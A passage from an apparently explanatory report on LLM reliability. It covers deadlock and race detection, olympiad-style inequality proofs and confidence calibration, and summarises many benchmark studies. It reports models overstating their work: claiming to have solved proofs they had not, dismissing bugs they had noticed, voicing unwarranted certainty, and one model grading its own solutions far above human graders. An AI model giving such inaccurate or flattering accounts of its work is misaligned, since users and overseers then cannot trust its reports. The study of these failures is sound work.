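x = 4, then x = 2, then y = 1, then y = 3, then x = 4,

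which would put x = 4 before itself. Total store order keeps each thread's writes in sequence, so the same argument works. Under partial store order, thread 1's writes can arrive in reverse, and the order y = 1, y = 3, x = 4, x = 2 produces the result.

GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 said that this could not happen, even under partial store order. GPT-4 said that it could, but did not give an order of writes that would cause it. Over all 25 tests, GPT-4 had the best accuracy, at 72%. It predicted a failure in 21 and was right about 14 of them. Predicting a failure every time would have scored 56%, the same as GPT-4o. Even when a model's verdict was right, Jain and Purandare often found that its reason was wrong. The models correctly described how one thread's steps can change order, but then blamed the failure on reordering between threads. In the 2026 version, o1 did best on relaxed memory but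 still made mistakes, and every model struggled.

This weakness hardly affects the two lock examples. Standard locks ensure that one thread's writes are visible to the next thread that takes the lock, so code that protects all its shared data with them behaves as if memory were sequentially consistent. The weakness matters for homemade locks and for programs that coordinate threads through ordinary variables. A model can go through every interleaving of such a program correctly and still miss behavior the processor allows.

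### More misses than false alarms

A study that includes plenty of broken programs found the opposite bias from the false deadlock reports. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, tested 14 models on 500 tasks built from SV-COMP's C programs. Each task gives a program and a property, and the model has to decide whether the property holds on every run. There are five properties:

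- The program uses memory safely.
- No integer grows too large for its type.
- The program always terminates.
- It never calls a certain error function.
- It has no data races.

All five properties are universal claims of the same form as "this code cannot deadlock", though deadlock is not one of them. For each property, half the programs satisfy it and half violate it. With few exceptions, the models had to answer without a separate phase of extended reasoning.

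In one run of 6,994 evaluations, the models gave 1,217 wrong answers. In 1,069 of these, the model approved a program that violates the property, and the other 148 were false alarms. Half of the evaluations were of programs that violate the property, so the models missed about 31% of the violations and raised false alarms on about 4% of the sound programs.

The gap widened on longer programs, although even these had at most 400 lines:

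| Model | Sound programs approved, all lengths | Violations found, all lengths | Sound programs approved, 101–400 lines | Violations found, 101–400 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.3% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.9% | 90.8% | 88.8% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.9% | 84.2% | 92.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.4% | 56.9% | 97.4% | 34.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 97.8% | 50.2% | 98.5% | 12.5% |

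Mistral Large 3 approves nearly every longer program, so it looks excellent if one counts only the sound ones. Half of these programs have a violation, and among those it approves, the share is still about 47%, so its approval is almost no evidence that a program is sound. Among the programs Claude Opus 4.7 approves, the share is about 15%. These figures would change in a real project, where the share of faulty code is different, but the same calculation applies.

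Size does not explain the differences between models. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and found half the violations, while GPT-OSS 20B found 84%.

To find out why the models missed bugs, Bayer and colleagues reviewed some of the replies by hand and had Claude Opus 4.7 sort all 1,069 misses by cause. In 44%, the model's analysis left out the input or order of events that causes the failure. In 27%, it identified the bug and then dismissed it. For example, one program clears a 40-byte record by writing 41 bytes. Devstral 2 calculated both numbers correctly but described the extra byte as "still within the stack" and approved the program. Another 19% involved reasoning errors, such as bad arithmetic, and 8% confused "can" with "must", mostly about termination. The percentages are approximate because a language model did the sorting, and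 that model was also one of the 14 tested.

Of the five properties, data races are the most like deadlocks because both depend on the order in which threads run. The models missed 205 data races, about 29%, close to their miss rate on the other four properties combined. In 72 of those 205 cases (35%), the model noticed the race but dismissed it, often because the program would usually work. A model could likewise dismiss a deadlock that occurs only when threads switch at an unlucky moment.

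Models differed in how much worse they did at finding races in longer programs. Claude Opus 4.7 found 96.5% of races overall and 93.8% in programs of more than 100 lines, while its score on memory safety fell from 85.5% to 72.5%. Qwen3-Coder-30B found 37% of races overall and none in the longer programs. The race figures for longer programs are uncertain because, judging from the percentages, only eight of those programs had a race.

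Extended reasoning helps some models a great deal. It raised Qwen3-32B's overall score from 76.2% to 86.5%, which implies that the model found about 78% of violations instead of 57%. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained nothing from reasoning alone. Bayer and colleagues then trained it on 3,208 records from a symbolic execution tool, which follows a program's paths using symbols instead of particular inputs. With reasoning, the trained model found 67.3% of violations, up from 49.4% for the original model without reasoning. It also found more data races, although the tool does not check for them.

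*Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code* (Singh, Guha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Training a small model on explanations based on a race detector's reports raised its accuracy in predicting races from 64.3% to 72.8%.

Stronger models with more computing time do better still on some properties. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan et al., 2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about as well as the leading verification tools on SV-COMP's termination tasks when they could use extra computation for each answer. The models in the table above, whose approval meant little, are therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do with more computing time.

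But giving a correct verdict is easier than locating the fault, which a user needs to do to fix it. *DRPBench*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, requires models to name the variables and lines involved in each race. It has 1,003 SV-COMP programs with 549 races. Results are F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the races and raises few false alarms. Gemini 3 with extended reasoning came first of 15 models with 74.89%, and most scored below 60%. Models often failed to follow unusual forms of synchronization, where a reader can't rely on a familiar lock call. The programs and scoring differ from those of Bayer and colleagues, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly.

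### Writing concurrent code

Programmers also ask models to write threaded code, which a model may do safely by following good habits even if it can't analyse someone else's locks. In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 115 Java tasks, 43 from a textbook and 72 reworded variants. The model checker Java Pathfinder then explored the possible interleavings of each program that compiled, up to a limit on time and depth. GPT-5 did best, passing 77% of the tasks on its first attempt and 91% in at least one of three attempts.

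The paper's summary of errors lists 68 deadlocks and 77 data races for first attempts, but the figures for the individual models add up to 47 and 71. By either count, deadlocks are a small share of the 2,645 programs, more than a thousand of which did not compile. Counting deadlocks is a bad way to rank the models. Zephyr, a small model, has none because nearly all its programs failed to compile. Gemini 3 Pro, whose programs all compiled, has six deadlocks and five races. GPT-5 has two deadlocks and six races.

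Some of these "deadlocks" may not involve locks blocking each other. In the one report that Huang and colleagues print, the two blocked threads belong to a worker pool and are waiting for new tasks. No other thread is left to supply any, so the program never exits. This is a real bug, usually fixed by shutting down the pool, but the threads don't form a cycle in which each holds a lock that the next one needs, so someone who searched the code for opposite lock orders would not find it.

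Passing the check is good evidence that a program is correct, but not a guarantee. Huang and colleagues read 115 of the passing programs and found faults in nine, including threads that did not interact as the task required. How well models read or write code also does not establish whether several AI agents that share resources can avoid blocking one another.

### Missing access or faulty reasoning?

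Pinto argues instead that agents often make wrong diagnoses because they cannot see the information they need. In all five of the study's concurrency incidents, the agent lacked some information about the live system. This was the only problem in one incident, but Pinto also recorded a reasoning error in the other four. While investigating slow message delivery, for example, the agent went through six wrong explanations before it found the actual limit, a setting in a file it could have read at any time. It would still have needed live measurements to see that messages were reaching that limit.

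Pinto argues that code shows which interleavings are possible but not which one occurred. If a program contains three possible deadlocks, reading it more carefully won't reveal which of them stopped the system last night, but a log of which thread held each lock might. The argument is convincing for that kind of question.

The argument that reasoning is not the main obstacle is much weaker for the question of whether code can deadlock at all. Pinto supports it by citing the 2026 version of Jain and Purandare's study as evidence that models reliably detect races and deadlocks when they can see the whole program, but the published tables of the earlier version include no deadlocks to detect. In the tests by Bayer and colleagues, the models could see the whole program and still missed almost a third of the violations. More access to the code would not help when a model notices a bug but decides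 that it doesn't matter.

*Interrupt-Aware Static Detection of Deadlocks in Rust Operating Systems* (Li, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) includes a direct test on real deadlocks. These deadlocks involve only one lock, rather than two threads taking locks in opposite orders. A hardware interrupt, such as a key press, makes the processor suspend its current work and run a handler. If the suspended code holds a lock that the handler requests, the handler waits forever, because the suspended code cannot resume until the handler finishes.

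The Moros operating system can deadlock if someone presses a key at the instant a command is changing the keyboard layout. Tests rarely trigger the deadlock because the timing is so narrow, but the source code is enough to show that it is possible.

Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the source code of four operating systems, each 21,000 to 202,000 lines long. The model could search and read the files but not run anything. In one condition it also received 132 possible deadlocks from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Twenty-six of these were real and came from nine separate defects that the systems' maintainers confirmed.

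| Condition | Reports the model considered likely | Real deadlocks among them |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and the analyser's list | 29 | 25 |
| Source code only | 5 | 2 |

With the list, the model recognized 25 of the 26 real cases and rejected 102 of the 106 false ones. It had to check that the suspended code and the handler used the same lock, that interrupts were on at the time, and that a user could trigger the relevant code. The model reasoned well about locks without access to a running system. Without the list, the same model found two real cases in the same files.

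The comparison favours the analyser somewhat, because its own output defined the 26 cases. One defect can also produce several cases, so a model that reported each defect once could not have reached 26. But the unaided model found at most two of the nine defects, and no real deadlock that the analyser had missed. It also used more than three times as much computing, at an estimated cost of $41 compared with $12.

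These results suggest that searching is a large part of the difficulty. The model had access to every relevant line and could judge most of the candidates correctly, but it seldom found the right combination of lines by itself. A two-thread example on one screen requires little searching, but in 200,000 lines of code, a lock, the code that holds it and the interrupt handler that requests it may be in three different files.

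Even with the analyser's list, the model gave a low rating to one of the real deadlocks. Without the list, it was far less reliable when it reported no deadlocks. In the system called Motor-OS, it reported none, although both of the analyser's candidates were real.

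## Judging and proving inequalities

If a model wrongly judges a program to be free of deadlocks, the program may eventually freeze and reveal the mistake. A false inequality has no such visible failure, so someone has to find numbers that break it. Most people start with small cases, but Harold Shapiro's 1954 question shows that these can be badly misleading.

### A pattern that breaks at fourteen

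Put n positive numbers in a circle and divide each one by the sum of the next two. Shapiro asked whether the total is always at least n/2:

x₁/(x₂ + x₃) + x₂/(x₃ + x₄) + … + xₙ/(x₁ + x₂) ≥ n/2.

When all the numbers are equal, every fraction is 1/2 and the two sides agree. For three numbers a, b and c, the proof is short. Adding 1 to each fraction gives all three the same numerator, a + b + c. Writing p = b + c, q = c + a and r = a + b, the left side plus 3 is

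½(p + q + r)(1/p + 1/q + 1/r).

Multiplying out the two brackets gives 3 plus the pairs p/q + q/p, q/r + r/q and r/p + p/r. Each pair is at least 2, so the whole expression is at least 9/2 and the original sum is at least 3/2.

The trick fails for four numbers. Adding 1 to the first fraction gives the numerator x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and adding 1 to the second gives x₂ + x₃ + x₄, so there is no common factor to take out. A proof that covers n = 3 and ends with "the general case is similar" therefore leaves out the whole difficulty.

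The inequality is nevertheless true for every n from 3 to 13, and false for n = 14. Ando (2013), in *A New Proof of Shapiro Inequality*, gives these 14 numbers:

42, 2, 42, 4, 41, 5, 39, 4, 38, 2, 38, 0, 40, 0.

Their sum of fractions is about 6.999995, just under 7. Replacing each 0 with 0.01 makes all the numbers positive and still leaves the sum below 7.

Random testing would almost certainly miss this. If someone picks 14 numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, each fraction averages ln 2, about 0.693, so the sum averages 9.7. Even for very large n, the sum never drops below about 0.4946n, roughly 1% under the conjectured n/2, according to MathWorld's *Shapiro's Cyclic Sum Constant*.

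The counterexample for n = 14 can be extended to every larger even n. Repeating the first two numbers at the end of the list adds exactly 1 to the sum, because the two new fractions are x₁/(x₁ + x₂) and x₂/(x₁ + x₂). The right side also rises by 1, so the inequality still fails. For odd n, it holds up to 23 and fails from 25 onward, so it would also be wrong to assume from the failure at 14 that all larger cases fail.

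The true cases took decades to prove. *A cyclic sum*, published in 1979, offered only numerical evidence for even n up to 12 and odd n up to 23. Ando dates the proof for the even cases to 2002. A proof for the odd cases had appeared in 1989, but the 2002 paper still treated those cases as open, and Ando wrote a fuller proof.

### A true bound that is not the best one

A correct theorem can also lead to a wrong answer. Suppose someone asks for the smallest value of x + 4/(x + 1) when x ≥ 3. The inequality a + b ≥ 2√(ab) from the first section is known as the AM-GM inequality, because it compares the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean. Applying it to x + 1 and 4/(x + 1) gives

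(x + 1) + 4/(x + 1) ≥ 2√4 = 4,

and subtracting 1 gives x + 4/(x + 1) ≥ 3.

Every step is valid, and the result is true for all x ≥ 3. But 3 is not the smallest value. AM-GM gives equality only when its two terms are equal, which here means x + 1 = 2 and x = 1, outside the domain. At x = 3 the expression is 4, and

x + 4/(x + 1) − 4 = x(x − 3)/(x + 1),

which is never negative for x ≥ 3. The minimum is therefore 4.

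The claim "the expression is at least 3" is true, but "the minimum is 3" is false. A reader who checks only the algebra will find no error in the derivation of the first claim and may accept the second too. The reader can catch the mistake by checking where equality occurs and whether that point is allowed.

### Two tasks and five judges

Shapiro's inequality would be a poor test for a language model, which might have memorised the answer. For *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) asked medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, to write new problems. Their benchmark, IneqMath, appeared in June 2025 with 200 test problems. A second group of experts checked each one, and the team moved the easier problems out of the test set.

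Software can't easily grade a free-form proof, so each problem asks for a short answer. In 96 problems the model has to find the best constant, as in the a + b ≥ c√(ab) example from the first section. In the other 104 it has to choose the relation between two expressions from ≤, ≥, =, <, > and "none of the above". The prompt also asks for clear, rigorous steps.

A language model then compares the answer with the correct one, allowing for equivalent forms such as 1/√2 and √2/2. Four more judges, also language models, each look for one kind of flaw in the steps. A solution passes only if all five judges accept it.

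| Judge of the steps | What it rejects | Average share of solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Toy case | a general conclusion drawn from a few chosen values | 59.7% |
| Logical gap | an important claim with no justification | 85.0% |
| Numerical approximation | rounded values used in place of exact ones | 26.9% |
| Numerical computation | wrong arithmetic | 6.8% |

GPT-4.1 produced a typical toy-case argument. Given two expressions in a, b and c, it tried a = b = c = 1, then 1, 4 and 16, then some other values, and concluded that the tests "strongly support" the relation ≤. That was the right answer, but the same method would also have supported Shapiro's inequality for 14 numbers, which is false.

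One of o4-mini's solutions has a logical gap that is harder to see. The problem was to find the maximum of

abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab

for positive numbers that add up to 5. The model argued that the expression stays the same when the five letters rotate, so the maximum must occur when all five are equal, which gives 5. The answer is right, but the reason is bad. The expression ab + bc + cd + de + ea has the same symmetry and also equals 5 when all the numbers are 1. With a = b = 2.2 and c = d = e = 0.2 it is 5.8.

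In a problem about triangles whose sides add up to 3, GPT-4o miscalculated (1/2)³ as 1/6 and concluded that a certain expression is at least 79/18, about 4.39, for every such triangle. It then calculated a value of 13/3, about 4.33, for the equilateral case but did not point out that this contradicted its bound. It still chose the correct relation.

### Right answers with unsound steps

Sheng and colleagues tested 29 models, most with a limit of 10,000 tokens per reply. The last column below shows how often a right answer came with steps that every judge accepted, calculated as the overall score divided by the share of right answers.

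| Model | Right answer | Right answer and accepted steps | Right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 15% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 8% |

Grok 3 mini had the most right answers, but its written reasoning almost never passed. Its score fell by 65.5 percentage points, the largest fall of any model, when the reasoning was graded as well.

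The token limit lowered some models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 7% of the answers right in the main test, but it passed 43% of a 40-problem sample overall in a later experiment with more tokens. Its near-perfect arithmetic scores in the main test probably mean that many replies ended before they reached any arithmetic. o3 also improved with more tokens, but it levelled off at about 31%. o1's score stayed at 8% when the limit rose from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens.

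Larger models gave more right answers, but their overall scores barely rose. According to the IneqMath project page, adding worked examples to the prompt usually changed the overall score by less than two points, and three examples cut o1's right answers from 62.5% to 53.0%.

Telling the model which theorem to use helped more. On 200 training problems, naming the theorems from the textbook solution raised overall scores by up to 11 points, with o3-mini gaining the most. But this hint gives away part of the solution, and a user who needs help with a proof seldom knows which theorem will work. When the researchers supplied only the most commonly used theorems, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved and several weaker models did worse.

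Sheng and colleagues also had models criticize and revise their own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 43% to 48%, but that is only two more solutions on 40 problems, so the gain could be chance. One printed revision does fix a real gap. In the first version, o4-mini claimed that "checking the second derivative" confirms a minimum but never computed the derivative. It identified this omission in its critique and added the calculation in the revision.

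### Judges that pass bad proofs

These results depend on the judges. Sheng and colleagues split the work among five judges because a single model asked to assess whole solutions agreed poorly with human graders. They tested the five judges on about 80 human-labelled solutions and report an average F1 score of 0.93 out of 1. That average includes a perfect score for the judge that compares answers, and the four step judges alone average 0.91. The researchers also used these solutions to choose the model behind each judge, so the scores probably overstate how well the chosen models perform.

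The numerical-computation judge is by far the weakest, with a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.98. Its published percentages are consistent with a test on 79 solutions, 47 with correct arithmetic and 32 with errors. The judge accepted 46 of the 47 correct ones (the recall) but also 22 of the 32 with errors, so only 46 of the 68 solutions it accepted had correct arithmetic (the precision). If precision and recall instead measured how well it detected errors, it would have rejected 68 of the 79 solutions, which is hard to reconcile with its 7% rejection rate in the main test. Arithmetic errors are therefore probably much more common than the 6.8% in the table of judges.

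The other three step judges were also more likely to accept a flawed solution than to reject a good one. Each rejected only one solution that was free of the flaw it checks for. If such mistakes are independent, a sound solution would pass all four judges about 91% of the time, so wrongful rejections explain little of the fall from 62.5% to 8%.

Two examples in the paper's appendix suggest that even the low scores may be too high. Both are solutions that Sheng and colleagues mark as correct. In one, o4-mini returns to the triangle problem and has to show that, when a + b + c = 3,

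a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3 ≥ 13/3.

The solution correctly derives a² + b² + c² ≥ 3 and abc ≤ 1, then adds them to get a lower bound of 3 + 4/3. This step is invalid because abc ≤ 1 is an upper bound on abc, and the proof needs a lower bound. The same reasoning would prove a² + b² + c² + 4abc ≥ 7, which is false for the triangle with sides 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4, where the left side is about 6.82. The expert comment printed below the solution nevertheless calls the argument rigorous.

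The other solution rests on a bound that o4-mini describes as valid for all positive numbers:

(v + w)/√((u + v)(u + w)) < 2u/(2v + w) + 2u/(2w + v).

For u = 0.1 and v = w = 1, the left side is about 1.82 and the right side about 0.13. The appendix prints four solutions marked correct, and these two are unsound. None of the four step judges is designed to check symbolic algebra, a gap that Sheng and colleagues list among their limitations.

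In other places the rules are stricter than mathematics requires. The approximation judge must reject any calculation with rounded values, even if the rounding error is far too small to affect the conclusion. In one of its model examples, the judge rejects the claim that a sum of about 114.7 is greater than 114. Ando's proof of Shapiro's inequality would fail the same rule because it relies on decimal roots and computer-drawn graphs.

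A flawed proof also does not make the inequality false. Of the 200 test problems, o1 answered 125 correctly, and 109 of those solutions failed on their steps. In all 109 the final statement was true. Nor is every wrong answer a false inequality. A model that gave 3 as the best lower bound in the AM-GM example would lose the mark, although the expression really is at least 3. IneqMath therefore does not measure how often a model asserts a false inequality. It shows how often the written argument gives a reader good reason to believe the answer, and in early 2025 that was seldom. (What models do when a user asks them to prove a false statement is a separate question, which the section on retractions takes up.)

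### Olympiad proofs graded by people

Human graders found the same weakness in proofs on other topics. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, four times each. All the graders had been on a national olympiad team or had competed for a place on one. Two graders marked each solution out of 7, with partial credit for real progress, so a perfect paper would score 42.

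The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 came first with 12.6 points, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, and the other seven models scored 2.0 or less. Of the top four, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the problems became public, so the others may have had some advantage. Six problems are enough to separate the top four from the rest, but not to rank the models within either group.

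Nearly all of the 264 solutions claimed to have solved the problem. The graders noted two clear exceptions, both by o3, which conceded on problem 2 that it could not give a rigorous solution. The seven weakest models wrote 168 solutions, and only one of those received full marks. A claim of success from these models was therefore almost no evidence that the solution was correct. Petrov and colleagues point out that people who fail an olympiad problem usually know they have failed.

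Models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted it for all cases. This reasoning fails for Shapiro's inequality, which holds for small n but not for all n. Claude 3.7 made a less obvious version of the mistake in a proof, when it showed a property for one coefficient of a polynomial and then used it for every coefficient. Other solutions called a crucial step trivial and skipped it. In all four of its attempts at problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find.

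Training that rewards a final answer may have made matters worse. One problem asks for all positive whole numbers k that make a certain expression a whole number. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even k works, then put only 2 in the box for its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training in which software reads the answer from such a box and rewards the model if it matches the correct one.

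They also tried using models as graders, with the marking scheme and a correct solution in the prompt. The table shows average scores out of 42.

| Solutions by | Human graders | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
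| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

When o3-mini graded its own solutions, it gave them more than 20 times the score that people did. The best grader was o4-mini, but it overrated solutions by OpenAI's models by 8.5 points on average and those by other companies' models by 2.8. The clearer writing of OpenAI's models may explain some of this difference. Whatever its cause, the difference casts some doubt on the ranking in IneqMath. All five of IneqMath's judges are OpenAI models, two of the four step judges are o4-mini, and the top four models in the main test are also OpenAI's. But IneqMath's judges answer much narrower questions, which may make them less likely to favor OpenAI's models.

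### From 30% to full marks

Models improved quickly after these tests. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took first place on the IneqMath leaderboard. It got 66.5% of the answers right, and 47.0% were right with steps that also passed the judges. It had a limit of 30,000 tokens, so the comparison with the earlier table is not quite fair, but the change is large. About 71% of GPT-5's right answers passed the step judges, compared with 13% of o1's. Drawing conclusions from toy cases had almost disappeared, at 4.5% of solutions, but the judge still found logical gaps in 31%.

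Olympiad results rose faster. In July 2025, four months after the USA olympiad that Petrov and colleagues used, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO. AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% on the 2026 IMO (AFP, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, July 2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well (NDTV, July 2026). IMO problems require proofs, so a system can't get full marks by guessing the right constant.

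A system with a perfect score on six problems may still write a fair number of bad proofs. If it wrote a complete proof nine times out of ten, it would get all six right about half the time. A contest result for a company's best system also doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot leaves a gap when a student asks for a quick proof.

In August 2025, nearly three in ten of the right answers from the top model on the IneqMath leaderboard still contained unsound reasoning. Given the olympiad results, the best systems probably now do much better on problems of this kind. But the IneqMath figures are more than a year old and can't be used to estimate the rate for the models of late 2026. Strong models do still produce bad proofs. The GPT-6 Pro draft described among the recorded cases contained a major error, and so did the version meant to fix it.

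## What confidence means and how it is measured

People who can't check a proof or trace every lock in a program often judge an answer by how sure it sounds. Researchers use "confidence" to mean at least four different things, and an answer can score high on one and low on another.

### Four meanings of confidence

**Assertive wording** is the tone of the reply, as when Gemini assured the Cursor user that its changes were safe. Training can encourage this tone whether or not the model is reliable. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, and the model learns to produce what they reward. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers from 18 models to elementary questions. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt on 39% of the questions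 they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. A second AI judge put the figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. Nobody labelled the correct answers for doubt, so it is unclear whether a hedge from one of these models is a sign of a wrong answer.

**A stated probability** is a number the model writes when someone asks for it, generated as text like the rest of the reply. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), for example, includes in each four-option question a request for a whole number from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a random guess.

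**Token probability** is the probability the model computes for its own words. It is easy to interpret when the answer is one letter from A to D. It can mislead when the answer is longer, because it measures how likely the words are given everything before them. After a page of faulty reasoning that ends "so the graph has no loop", the words "cannot deadlock" may be almost certain to follow.

**Agreement** is the share of repeated attempts, each in a fresh conversation, that end in the same answer.

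*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how much two measures of confidence can differ. GPT-4.1 made 554 placement decisions in a collaborative task and got 53% of them right. Its token probabilities averaged 97%, but the beliefs it stated when asked averaged 55%.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record: of all the answers it gives at 80%, about 80% are right. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the two numbers in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

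ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|.

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, and n is the total. The Brier score uses no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence cᵢ, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome aᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − aᵢ)².

Lower is better for both.

Suppose a model gives ten deadlock verdicts, states 95% confidence in each, and gets seven right. All ten fall in one bin, so the calibration error is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, a gap of 25 percentage points. The Brier score is

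(7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²)/10 = 0.2725,

and nearly all of it comes from the three errors. If the model had stated 70% each time, the calibration error would be zero and the Brier score

(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21.

Stating 50% every time always gives 0.25, so by this measure the 95% verdicts are worse than admitting complete ignorance.

Ten verdicts are enough to cast doubt on the 95%. If the true accuracy were 95% and errors were independent, three or more errors in ten would occur only about 1% of the time. But seven correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so they don't establish that it is 70%.

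### Good calibration can still be useless

The model that assigns 70% confidence to every verdict is perfectly calibrated on these ten, but its confidence scores don't show which three are wrong. A more useful model might assign 100% to five verdicts, all of them right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right. Its calibration error is also zero, but a user with limited time would know which five to check.

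AUROC measures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| Confidence in the ten verdicts | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all ten | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.50 |
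| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 100% for five, 40% for five | 0 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

For GPT-4.1's placement decisions, rescaling the token probabilities with a single fitted parameter cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 44 points to almost nothing. The AUROC stayed low, at 0.64 before and 0.62 after, so the rescaled probabilities were no better at picking out the errors. The Brier score improved from 0.44 to 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from stating 53% confidence for every decision. The calibration error was still 0.16 despite the near-zero average gap, because overconfidence in some bins can cancel underconfidence in others when confidence and accuracy are averaged over all decisions.

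### Overconfidence in earlier models

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested five models from GPT-3.5 to o1. They used an algorithm to generate new yes-or-no reasoning problems, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points for o1 and 60 for GPT-3.5. The models stated similar confidence although their accuracy differed widely, so comparing their confidence would not have helped anyone choose a better model.

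Human participants got 66% of answers right and estimated that they had got 70%. They were less well calibrated when they felt completely certain, as they were then right 81% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The big difference was at lower confidence, where the accuracy of GPT-4o and o1 fell by about 25 points for each 10-point drop in stated confidence. By that estimate, answers that either model gave with 90% confidence were right only 55–60% of the time.

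In a second experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing a model's. This raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it also raised their overconfidence, by 4.2 points if they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw its confidence. Adding the confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy, so showing a badly calibrated figure can be worse than showing none.

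Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked people and chatbots to estimate their score on a whole set of questions, before and after answering. Bittel reports in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that both groups were too optimistic beforehand, but only the people became more realistic afterwards. The most extreme result came from a game of identifying 20 sketches. Gemini predicted that it would get 10.03 right on average, got 0.93, and then estimated that it had got 14.40. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as the people did. The researchers tested successive versions of the chatbots over two years, so the problem was not confined to one release. The tasks were trivia, sketches and predictions about football and the Oscars, which are very different from questions about lock order.

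Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, detected overconfidence without deciding who was right. Ten models held 60 debates on public policy, and after each of three speeches both sides privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the stated chances should average 50%, but the average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last. When a model debated a copy of itself, its average confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When it was also told that its chance was exactly 50%, its average started at 50.0% but rose to 57.1% by the end.

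In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up putting their chance of winning at 75% or higher. Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible, which is a little too strong. Each side gave its estimate before seeing the other's latest speech, and two well-calibrated debaters with different information can occasionally both expect to win. But they can't do so on average over many debates, so the 83.3% average is better evidence of overconfidence. Human college debaters in an earlier study averaged 65%, so people overrate their chances in debates too.

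### Calibration in 2026

The models in those three studies are now old, and newer ones do better on some tests. In *ConfidenceBench*, from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and its stated confidence followed its accuracy closely. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly (82.7%) but was less well calibrated. The confidence of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was almost unrelated to whether it was right.

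Other results from the same year are worse:

- **Answers based on searched documents:** OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, according to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026). Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and mildly overconfident when the evidence was hard to find.
- **Medical questions:** GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 8.4 to 16.0 points in *Jev in Medicine* (2026).
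- **Facts about particular cultures:** In *MSQA* (2026), most models were right only 20–50% of the time even when they stated more than 90%. GPT-5.2 did best, but its calibration error was still 34 points.

Overconfidence can depend more on the type of question than on the model. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested several models built to make yes-or-no decisions. The choice of dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%. Good calibration on general knowledge therefore doesn't show that a model's 95% confidence is reliable on questions about locks.

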